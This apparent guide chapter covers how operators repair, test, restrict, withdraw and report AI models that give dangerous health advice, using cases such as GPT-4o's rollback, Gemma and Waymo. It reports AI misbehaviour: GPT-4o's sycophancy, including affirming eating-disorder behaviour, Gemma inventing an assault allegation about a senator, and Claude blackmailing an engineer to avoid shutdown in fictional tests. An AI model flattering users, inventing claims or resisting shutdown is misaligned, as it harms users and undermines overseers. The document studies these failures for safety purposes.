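Google declined to discuss individual removals. It said that when AI Overviews miss context, it works on "broad improvements" and also acts under its policies where appropriate. It also said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate" and high-quality websites supported it. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) quotes a longer statement in which the company added that the vast majority of its overviews are accurate.

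That reply only partly answers the complaint. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that people with serious liver disease can get normal results, and the summaries didn't warn of this. Every number in a summary could be right and the reader could still be falsely reassured. Correcting the sources wouldn't help, because the websites may have contained the warning that the summary left out.

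The two removals also seem inconsistent with Google's earlier description of its methods. Google wrote in *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 blog post about a previous batch of bad summaries, that it doesn't simply fix queries one by one but makes changes that help broad sets of queries, including new ones. The January removals may have been a stopgap while Google prepared a broader change, which would be a sensible use of a narrow block, but outsiders can't tell because Google doesn't comment on them.

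Google could remove a summary and still show the user search results. When Gizmodo tried the two original searches on the Tuesday, they returned short excerpts from ordinary web pages. A chatbot has no such results to show instead, which is another reason to have the pharmacist's message ready.

### Instructions, filters and sources

A change to the system prompt can cover rewordings that a block would miss. The engineer might add: "Before saying that two medicines can be taken together, check whether they share an active ingredient, and add up the daily dose." The model can apply this to any pair of products whose ingredients it can identify. If it can't identify paracetamol as an ingredient of the hot-drink powder, the new line won't help.

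The line needs careful wording. "Never advise on combining medicines" would stop the dangerous answer, but also most of the useful ones. The system prompt also precedes every other conversation, so the engineer has to check the assistant's answers on subjects unrelated to medicine. For example, a line Anthropic added to make Claude less wordy helped make it worse at programming.

A filter can check the finished answer before the user sees it. For this fault, the operator could build one that looks up both products in a medicines database and blocks any answer that would put the user over the daily limit. It would miss products that aren't in the database, such as a remedy bought abroad.

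Filters that classify text by its meaning cover more cases but make more mistakes. Suppose one of these blocks 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly blocks 2% of safe ones. Of the 40,000 similar conversations a week, 1,200 contain the unsafe answer. The filter would stop 1,140 of those and let through 60, or 0.15% of all the similar conversations. It would also block 776 of the 38,800 safe answers, so about two in five blocked answers would have been fine. Running the same filter on a million other health answers could block another 20,000 safe ones for almost no benefit, so it is better to run it only on conversations about medicines.

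If the bad advice came from a retrieved passage, the operator can correct the passage in its own database within minutes. It can't edit somebody else's website, but it can exclude the page or the whole site. In 2024 Google limited the use of user-generated content in answers where such content could offer misleading advice. But weak sources can affect a whole product. *Google Search*, a review of Google's AI answers by the American children's charity Common Sense Media, found that the answers treated forum and social media posts as equal in authority to medical institutions.

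Excluding forums from answers about doses would be an easy decision for most operators. Answers about rare conditions would lose more, because patients' own accounts may be the only detailed information online. The engineer should also rerun the question with the bad passage removed, because the model may have learned the same mistake in training.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

A rollback is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know what caused the fault. If an update introduced the fault, the previous version should be free of it. OpenAI rolled back an update in April 2025 that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and it published two accounts of what happened.

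The behaviour was dangerous as well as irritating. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

According to the second, longer account, OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, then spent two days watching user feedback and internal data. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

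So the agreeable version was in use for up to five days. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though not all of them will have used it on those days. It later wrote that changing the system prompt had reduced much of the harm, but gave no figures.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in GPT-4o for a while before the release, but they had no test for it in the release process and hadn't listed it for hands-on checks. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, however, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results over the testers' impressions and released the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

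The A/B test was a poor guide because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, which favour a model that tells people what they want to hear. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although they included some questions about suicide and health.

OpenAI's explanation changed within days. It first attributed the fault to giving short-term feedback too much weight. On 2 May it said instead that it believed several changes had together weakened the main training signal keeping sycophancy in check. If OpenAI had waited for a settled explanation before acting, users would have had the faulty version for longer.

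OpenAI then announced changes to its release process:

- Problems with behaviour, including hallucination and unreliability, can block a release, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement and the numbers look good.
- The tests before release include sycophancy.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

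The first of these plans is the most useful against harmful advice, because a doctor who tries a new version may notice something wrong long before there is a test for it. OpenAI's own statements aren't enough to show how well it has followed the plans.

A rollback also removes anything good in the update, which for GPT-4o included attempts to make better use of memory and fresher data. It helps only if the older version lacks the fault. The June 2025 answers in Scott Winters's lawsuit, for example, came after the GPT-4o rollback. Before rolling back to fix the paracetamol answer, the engineer should run the same conversations on the older version. If it also fails 3% of the time, the fault existed before the update.

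### Why training on the reported case may not be enough

Only the developer can change the model itself, usually by training it further on examples of good answers. If the developer trains it on many versions of the conversation that went wrong, paired with correct replies, the model may get that conversation right but still make the same kind of mistake elsewhere.

The best-documented example concerns a different kind of misbehaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal unethically, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training it on answers in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to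 about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this text reduced it to about 1%.

Training on scenarios resembling the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The researchers worried that such training would "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". It also makes the test less useful as a warning sign, because a good score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

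The researchers got better results with examples that looked nothing like the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. These examples produced the same improvement on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. The quality of the answers mattered most. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

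By analogy, training a model on 10,000 conversations about capsules and hot-drink powders might teach it to mention paracetamol whenever someone has a cold. The operator would keep receiving flags about allergy tablets and caffeine pills. Examples that compare ingredients and add up doses across many kinds of medicine, with the reasoning written out, seem more likely to fix all three problems. This is an extrapolation, because Kutasov and colleagues studied an AI's conduct in invented dilemmas, not medical knowledge. They also consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards. If the model is only wrong about what one brand contains, training on that fact may be enough.

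Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now puts more of its effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. That work could eventually help a developer tell whether retraining has removed a fault or only hidden it.

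There is also some evidence that targeted training can work well. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude searched for ways to train ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, out of other models. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen during the search and in simulated multi-turn conversations. In a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude took 60 hours to find just over 2,000 training examples that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model.

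One likely reason for the better result is that each method had to do well on several different tests at once, typically three to five, so a trick that worked on only one would have scored badly. The main limit is that the technical report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers failures for which researchers had already built public tests. A newly reported dangerous answer has none, so the developer has to write varied tests before it can train against the fault in this way.

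Retraining can also make a model refuse more often. Anthropic rejected any method that reduced the model's general abilities, but it checked only a limited set of abilities and acknowledges that others may have declined.

### Testing the repair

Before anyone writes the fix, someone other than the engineer should collect rephrasings of the question and split them in half. The engineer can use one half while working on the repair, but shouldn't see the other half, the held-out set, until the repair is ready. In Google's case, a person who had thought about how patients and nurses type would probably have put "lft reference range" in such a set. If the engineer patches a failure that the held-out questions exposed, those questions are no longer a fair test and somebody has to write new ones.

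The set should also include other pairs of products that share an ingredient. Nobody had checked Tessa this broadly when its operator and vendor fixed its first two bad answers one at a time.

Suppose the operator wants evidence that the repair has cut the rate of unsafe answers from 3% to below 0.1%. By the rule of three, the operator needs about 3,000 reruns with no unsafe answers.

One unsafe answer among the 3,000 raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, so the repair hasn't passed. The operator could instead plan for about 4,750 reruns and allow one unsafe answer, or about 6,300 and allow two. It should choose the number of reruns in advance, because adding more until the result looks acceptable makes it more likely to pass a bad repair.

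A repair has to be much better than 0.1% to have a good chance of passing:

| True rate after the repair | Chance of 3,000 safe answers in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.001% | 97% |

A repair that reduces the rate to 0.05% meets the target but would fail this test almost four times in five. Rejecting an adequate repair that often is reasonable for a critical fault, though perhaps not for a minor one.

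The calculation is valid only if the reruns are a random sample of real conversations. Running 300 wordings ten times each also gives 3,000 answers, but they are much weaker evidence. If 1% of all wordings always produced the dangerous answer, the real rate would be ten times the target, yet there would be a 5% chance that none of those wordings was among the 300. It is better to draw 3,000 different conversations from the logs and replay each once.

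A clinician would need 50 hours to read 3,000 answers at a minute each. An AI model can screen them first, as it can when the operator estimates the original rate. If the model misses one unsafe answer in ten, the operator needs about 3,330 reruns to support the same limit.

The operator should also test the repair on safe questions, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass the first test. It could put 500 safe questions about medicines, including the one about paracetamol and ibuprofen, to the old and new versions and have a clinician count refusals and answers too vague to be useful. Suppose these rise from 2% to 8%. Among 38,800 safe conversations a week, about 2,300 more people would not get a proper answer. A few of them will take a wrong dose or leave a child's fever untreated as a result. The operator might still accept the repair for a few days, but it should keep working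 on a better one.

### Release and monitoring

A staged release gives the repaired version to a small share of users first. If 1% of users get it, about 400 of the week's similar conversations will run on it. At the old rate, about 12 of those would contain the unsafe answer, so it would be obvious if the repair had failed completely. But 400 conversations can't confirm that the rate is below 0.1%, since a rate several times higher could easily produce no unsafe answers. Releasing it to 10% of users would cover about 4,000 conversations a week, which is enough.

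Users outside the first group should keep the restriction in the meantime. Staff should read the first group's answers the same day, in time to warn anyone who gets dangerous advice. They should also decide beforehand which results would stop the release. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, but mainly measured whether people liked the answers.

After the full release, a clinician can keep reading a random sample of conversations. If the sample includes 100 similar conversations a week and the rate of unsafe answers returns to 3%, the clinician would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer in the first week. A slow return to 0.2% could go unnoticed for months, so the sample should be larger for critical faults.

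Later updates can undo the repair. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on earlier. The same corrective examples might therefore work on this year's model but not on the next one. Anthropic didn't test whether its improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

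The operator should therefore save the flagged conversation and the held-out questions, and rerun them before any change to the model or the system prompt goes live. For cold remedies this matters most in early autumn, because few people ask about them in summer, so a fault brought back by a June update could go unreported for months.

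## When should the assistant be withdrawn?

A repair can take weeks and may fail its tests. Until it passes, the operator has to decide how much of the assistant to keep running. In the paracetamol case, the operator has blocked questions about combining painkillers and left everything else on. Some people would want the operator to take the whole assistant offline, as NEDA did with Tessa.

A high danger grade doesn't by itself determine whether an assistant should be withdrawn. The FDA's recall classes indicate how dangerous a fault is, not what to do about it. Tandem's customers kept using their insulin pumps throughout a Class I recall, the most serious class.

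### The options short of withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five ways for a developer to limit a model already in use. The paper addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. The last column of this table adapts the five measures to dangerous advice given to one user.

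| Measure | Purpose in a catastrophe | Use after a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict certain users | Shut out people who misuse the model | Protect a group, for example by switching off diet advice for teenagers |
| Limit how often people can use it | Slow down the mass production of misinformation | Very little |
| Restrict a capability or feature | Filter out designs for biological weapons | Filter answers about doses, or switch off memory |
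| Restrict a use | Ban high-stakes applications | Stop answering questions about combining medicines |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, or destroy it | Withdraw the assistant |

Limits on how often the assistant can be used suit this case poorly because they reduce the harm and the benefit together. Halving the number of conversations about cold remedies would halve both the number of people who get the dangerous answer and the number who get a good one. Resetting long chats, which O'Brien and colleagues list as a way to curb a model's abilities, could be more useful. If ChatGPT's advice to Scott Winters did get worse as his history grew, a reset might have removed the conditions that caused the fault.

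Their general approach also transfers well. They recommend a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filters, and a high one for shutdown. Like Microsoft, they separate containing the harm from repairing the cause. They also want developers to agree on fallbacks in advance with customers who would be in danger without the service. A fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. For the pharmacy chain's assistant, it might be a phone line to the chain's pharmacists.

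O'Brien and colleagues' standard for restoring a withdrawn model doesn't suit an assistant that has given one user dangerous advice. They want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. Even the best chatbots sometimes give medical advice that could kill someone, so applying the same standard to dangerous advice would keep all of them offline permanently.

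### Comparing the harm on each side

While a fault remains, the expected harm is:

> conversations per week × unsafe rate × chance that the user acts on the answer × harm per case × weeks until the repair

Switching something off also has a cost:

> (value that users lose per week + harm per week from what they use instead) × weeks until the repair

The formula leaves out the operator's lost revenue because it isn't a harm to users. The number of weeks appears on both sides, so a slow repair increases both without changing which is larger. This doesn't hold for one-off losses. If some users leave for good after any withdrawal, that loss counts more heavily against a one-day withdrawal than against a longer one.

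Suppose the assistant has 10 million conversations a week, and 40,000 of them are about combining similar remedies. If 3% of the answers are unsafe, 1,200 people get dangerous advice. If 10% of those people follow it, that is 120 people a week. The earlier examples assumed 25%, which would make it 300. Both estimates of how many people follow the advice are guesses, and the lower one makes it harder to justify switching anything off.

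As in the decision about warning users, we assume that one in 100 people who follow the advice suffers a serious liver injury, equivalent to losing roughly 10,000 hours of life. The fault then seriously injures about 1.2 people a week, and the average harm is 100 hours per person who follows the advice, or 12,000 hours a week in total.

Withdrawing the assistant would deprive users of 10 million conversations a week. Dividing 12,000 hours by 10 million gives about four seconds per conversation. Withdrawal would therefore be better than doing nothing only if the average conversation were worth less than about four seconds of the user's time, which is very unlikely.

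Users lose only 40,000 conversations if the topic is restricted, so the restriction breaks even if each conversation is worth 18 minutes. A pharmacist's fixed message can answer most of these questions nearly as well as the assistant, so users probably lose much less than that per conversation.

The restriction will miss some relevant questions. If it misses 5% of them, six people a week will still act on the bad advice. Withdrawing the rest of the assistant would protect those six, but would be worthwhile only if the average remaining conversation were worth less than about a fifth of a second.

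### Counting only injuries

Withdrawing the assistant can injure people as well as inconvenience them. For example, a parent might not learn that a child's rash needs urgent care. These injuries count even if one reasonably holds that no number of small conveniences should outweigh damage to somebody's liver. Suppose 500,000 of the 10 million weekly conversations are about health. If more than one in about 420,000 of those would prevent a serious injury that nothing else would, withdrawal would injure more people than the fault does. The true rate is unknown, and many people would find the answer elsewhere, but this threshold is very low.

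A badly designed restriction can also do more harm than the fault. The assistant's faulty answer leads 120 of the 40,000 people, or 0.3%, to take the double dose. If the operator blocks the question and shows nothing, some people will take both remedies without checking. If more than 0.3% of the 40,000 do so, the block will cause more overdoses than the fault did. The restriction therefore needs to include the fixed message about checking both labels.

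### What would justify withdrawal?

The next table varies the example and gives the break-even value of an average conversation in each case. Below that value, withdrawal would be the better choice. The restriction blocks 95% of the relevant questions unless the row gives another figure. The calculation leaves out harm from whatever people use instead. Including that harm would make withdrawal less attractive.

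| Case | Harm per week if the operator does nothing | Withdrawal beats doing nothing below | Withdrawal beats restriction below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12,000 hours | 4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| The restriction blocks only 20% of relevant questions | 12,000 hours | 4 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| The fault affects all 500,000 health conversations | 150,000 hours | 54 seconds | 3 seconds |
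| One in ten people who act on the advice dies, losing 50 years of life | 5.3 million hours | 32 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| A pharmacy's cold-remedy assistant has only 50,000 conversations in total | 12,000 hours | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |

A weak restriction or a broader fault isn't enough to justify withdrawing a general assistant. A very deadly fault comes closer to justifying it. If the fault is very deadly and the operator has only the weak restriction, withdrawal is better whenever the average conversation is worth less than about 25 minutes. The operator should then probably take the assistant offline until somebody builds a better filter.

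The formula also favours withdrawal when users are vulnerable, because they may be more likely to act on bad advice and to suffer for it. Tessa's dieting tips might suit a healthy adult who wants to lose weight, but they are dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

A fault may also not be limited to one topic. Dangerous answers about paracetamol share some recognisable words, but an assistant that agrees with whatever the user proposes could do harm on any subject. Blocking topics would not contain this fault, and a filter would have to recognise bad judgement in general. OpenAI was able to roll back its overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, but an operator with no sound earlier version might have to withdraw its assistant.

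An unexplained change is dangerous for a similar reason. If answers suddenly get worse and nobody knows why, people may have flagged only some of the bad ones, so the operator can't put a sensible number into the formula. The obvious response is to roll back to the older version, and to withdraw the assistant briefly if that version has the same fault.

### Assistants with a single purpose

The pharmacy's assistant is a much better candidate for withdrawal because the fault affects most of its work. Blocking questions about combining remedies would leave it with only 12,000 conversations a week. A fault can also defeat a product's purpose. If people use a medicine checker to find out whether two products share an ingredient, and it often misses the match, they are better off reading the labels.

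Joe Braidwood, co-founder of the therapy chatbot Yara AI, shut it down in 2025 after deciding that it was too dangerous, as Lazzaro (2025) reports in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) quotes him as writing that when someone in crisis reaches out, AI becomes "Not just inadequate. Dangerous". A therapy app can't easily restrict conversations with people in distress, because they are its intended users, whereas a general assistant can hand those conversations over to a crisis line and still help everyone else.

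The distinction isn't absolute, since people in crisis also use general assistants and may not say they are in crisis. But the operator of a general assistant has an intermediate option that Yara didn't have.

### Google removes Gemma from one site

Google restricted its Gemma model after a complaint, though many headlines made this sound like a withdrawal. Someone had asked Gemma whether Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, had been accused of rape. *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Gemma invented an allegation and gave links to supposed news articles. Blackburn published a letter of complaint on 31 October 2025. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*.

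Google said that non-developers had been using the site to ask Gemma factual questions, which it had never intended the model to answer. Developers could still use the model through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Closing the website was a sensible way to stop casual users from relying on a model that invents facts. It also caused little disruption, since Google offers the public a different model, Gemini.

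But Google had released Gemma's weights, so anyone who had downloaded them could keep running the model. In a second letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already built the model into hundreds of applications and that people had downloaded it more than 200 million times. She was right that the removal did not affect those copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because nobody can enforce most of these restrictions once the weights are public.

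Blackburn also demanded that Google shut down its AI models until it could control them. That seems excessive, especially as she reported that Gemini did not invent the allegation when asked the same question. One good answer is weak evidence that Gemini would never invent the allegation, but it is no reason to take Gemini offline.

Google brought the Gemma family back to AI Studio about five months later with a new generation of models. Its launch post, *Gemma 4*, describes the models' reasoning abilities and security checks but doesn't mention false claims about real people, so outsiders can't tell whether Google had fixed the fault or just decided that enough time had passed.

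### Waymo stops using freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, faced the same choice between a restriction and a withdrawal. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

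Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, not just California. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Before the pause, Waymo had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

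The restriction worked well because it had a clear boundary. A car can detect whether it is on a freeway much more reliably than a chatbot can detect whether a conversation is about combining medicines. The regulator also acted on the risk of injury, without waiting for one to occur.

Waymo's good overall record didn't excuse the fault. The company says its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, but that average includes a great deal of driving with no construction workers nearby. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so the older miles may be a poor guide to how safe today's cars are. Similarly, a chatbot operator shouldn't use a good average score on health questions to excuse a known fault in its chatbot's advice about paracetamol.

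The pause could still lead to more injuries if passengers drive themselves on the freeway instead and Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers there. The regulator would need crash figures for freeways alone to estimate how many.

This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, it stopped freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. By 28 November it had recalled 4,488 cars because of 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and had no final fix, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

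### The case for precaution

Every number in the paracetamol calculation is uncertain, and the errors multiply. If the unsafe rate, the chance that a user acts on the advice and the harm per case were each three times as high as assumed, the expected harm would be 27 times as high, and the break-even value for withdrawal would rise from four seconds to about two minutes. A typical conversation is probably still worth more than that, but a manager should be much less confident about keeping the assistant running.

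A mistaken withdrawal is also easier to undo than a mistaken delay, because the operator can switch the assistant back on the next day but can't reverse a death. Yet the operator has an incentive to wait, since it loses money and customers when it shuts a product down, while users suffer the injuries. O'Brien and colleagues add that a cautious company may lose business to a less cautious competitor. Many dangerous medicines were withdrawn slowly, which suggests that delay is a realistic worry.

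O'Brien and colleagues mention two chatbots that their makers withdrew quickly. Microsoft took down Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta took down Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few people depended on either by then. Withdrawal therefore disrupts users least just after launch, which is also when the operator knows least about the assistant's faults. For both reasons, the threshold for withdrawing a new product should be lower than for an established one.

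### The case against overreaction

Taking away an assistant can hurt people who depend on it. When the makers of Dot, a companion app, announced its closure, they acknowledged that many users would lose "a friend, confidante, and companion" (Wilkins, *AI Companion App Shuts Down Amid Controversy*). Ending such an app abruptly could distress its users, even if there is reasonable doubt that it was good for them.

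Two mental health apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from one or both of the main app stores while Common Sense Media was evaluating them for *AI Mental Health Apps*. Together they had reported more than 3 million users. There was no notice, public explanation or referral to other care. As Common Sense Media points out, a hospital can't close a psychiatric unit without a transition plan.

Users who lose one assistant may also turn to a worse one. Earkick's chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, said in an article published by Fortune (2025) that millions of people use such tools and "they're not going back". She had a commercial interest in saying so, but her prediction is plausible. If half the people who lose access to an assistant take their questions to another chatbot with the same fault, withdrawal prevents at most half the harm.

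Frequent shutdowns could also make staff reluctant to report problems. A nurse or support worker who knows that one report might take a service away from millions of people will want to be very sure before sending it. Reporting a doubtful case is much easier if the likely result is that the assistant stops answering questions about painkillers for a night.

The case for precaution is strongest in the first hours, when nobody knows how far the fault extends. The incident commander could therefore block all questions about medicine doses on the first night, with a message referring users to 111, and narrow the block as the rerun results come in. If the fault turns out to affect only cold remedies, some users will have missed one night of advice on doses, whereas a block that starts too narrow would let more people get dangerous answers while the engineer looks for the fault's limits. Withdrawing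 the whole assistant would add little protection, because answers on unrelated subjects such as French verbs can't cause an overdose.

### Conditions for restarting

When an operator switches off a service, it should write down the conditions for restarting it before customers start asking for it back. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that service contracts should make an exception for emergency shutdowns, since a promise of near-constant availability could push a developer to restart a dangerous model.

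They also describe how drug companies paused Covid-19 vaccine trials after a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigates and can recommend restarting the trial, keeping it paused, or restarting slowly with more tests. Regulators then review the recommendation. The process takes the decision away from people who are eager to resume, but it can be cumbersome. AstraZeneca needed approval from five countries to continue one trial.

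For an AI assistant, reasonable conditions would be:

- The engineer can explain the fault, or has returned to an older version that passes the same tests.
- The repair has passed the held-out tests, and the assistant still answers safe questions.
- A clinician and an executive have approved the restart in writing. After a full withdrawal, an outside reviewer has checked the evidence too.
- Staff have tried to warn everyone who received the dangerous answer.
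- The operator has planned a staged release.

If the fault returns after a repair, as Waymo's did, the test that the repair passed must have left something out, and rerunning it is not enough. The engineer should find out how the failed conversations differed from the test questions, then write new questions that cover the difference.

An assistant for vulnerable people should also have human support before it returns to service. In Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, two services responded to a simulated crisis by getting a trained person on the phone with the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. This shows the standard is achievable, at least for services built around human oversight.

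Some assistants will never meet their conditions, and the operator should close these for good. The operator should give users notice where it can safely do so, let them save their conversations and direct them to other help. Yara replaced its service with a page that lists other resources and 988, the US suicide and crisis line, which people can call or text at any hour.

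## Which authorities must be told, and how soon?

A company that has restricted the topic and warned the woman may also have to tell a regulator. As of December 2026, that depends mainly on how it sells its assistant. Medical device rules usually require a company that sells a chatbot for medical advice to report a serious injury within days or weeks. If the company sells a general assistant that also answers health questions, it has no clear duty to report such an injury in the US or the UK. In the EU, the developer of the underlying model may have to report it.

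To test each law, suppose the woman took the midnight dose, spent two nights in hospital on acetylcysteine and recovered. Suppose the same thing also happened to one user each in France, California and New York.

### When is a chatbot a medical device?

In all three places, whether a product is legally a medical device depends on what the company intends it to do, judged largely by what it tells customers. In the US, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The FDA can infer this from labels, advertising and other statements. The EU's device regulation has a similar list of purposes, and its preamble excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it.

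British law also looks at the manufacturer's intended purpose. In 2023 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applied this test to language models. It considered a general model unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model that somebody has adapted or directed to a medical purpose is probably one.

US law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, who can check the reasoning themselves. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk consumer tools, such as certain symptom checklists. A chatbot sold for health advice could therefore meet the definition of a device and still go unregulated in practice.

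The FDA's recent statements suggest that it will not regulate general assistants. In January 2026 it loosened its policies on wellness products and on software for clinicians. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that companies could offer software that only provides information without FDA regulation. The agency has taken more interest in products with a stated medical purpose. In November 2025 its advisers discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which it had yet authorised.

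It is hard to tell whether some products count as medical devices. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet it invites users to connect their medical records and ask about them. Tessa's stated aim, to help prevent eating disorders, is close to the wording of the US definition of a medical device.

The test also gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. If two companies' chatbots gave the same wrong answer about paracetamol to the same number of people, only the company that advertises its chatbot for medical advice would have to report the injuries.

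### The EU AI Act's reporting rule

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, to report a serious incident to the national authority in the country where it happened. The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024).

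Article 73 has formally been in force since 2 August 2026, but in practice there is probably nothing to report under it before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act, including those rules and most of the duties of high-risk systems' providers, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These rules and duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter and wasn't postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions the Omnibus didn't postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026.

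Even then, Article 73 is unlikely to cover the paracetamol case. The sensitive uses include sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients, but not answering an ordinary health question. A chatbot sold for medical advice could be high-risk as a medical device. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) points out that for medical devices the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries go through the device regulation instead. (The draft leaves a space for an example at this point and doesn't fill it.)

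The draft is still a useful model because it explains what should count as serious harm from AI. It includes indirect harm, for example when a system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk and a doctor then misses the illness. Treatment to prevent lasting damage also counts, so the woman's acetylcysteine would qualify even if her liver recovered completely. The draft excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected user errors, but following an assistant's answer is neither.

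Unlike the US device rules on malfunctions, Article 73 requires a report only when there is actual harm. If the woman's sister had stopped her before the first double dose, it would not have required one.

According to the draft, a company that uses someone else's high-risk system should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also inform the authorities before changing the system in ways that could hinder a later investigation. The draft's examples include software updates and changes to log files, so an operator that wants to change its system prompt by midnight should notify the authority first.

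### Providers of the largest models

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the largest and most capable models, already have a separate duty under Article 55. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

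OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for this duty. Signatories have 15 days to report serious harm to health, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must also monitor the news, research papers and incident databases for cases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them.

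It is unclear whether one paracetamol overdose would count. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a single person's health, which favours reporting. But the Commission's draft notes that the definition was written for AI systems, not models. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities and to have a significant impact on the EU market. The code's four specified risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Failing to notice that two cold remedies share an ingredient doesn't fit any of these, and much weaker models make the same mistake.

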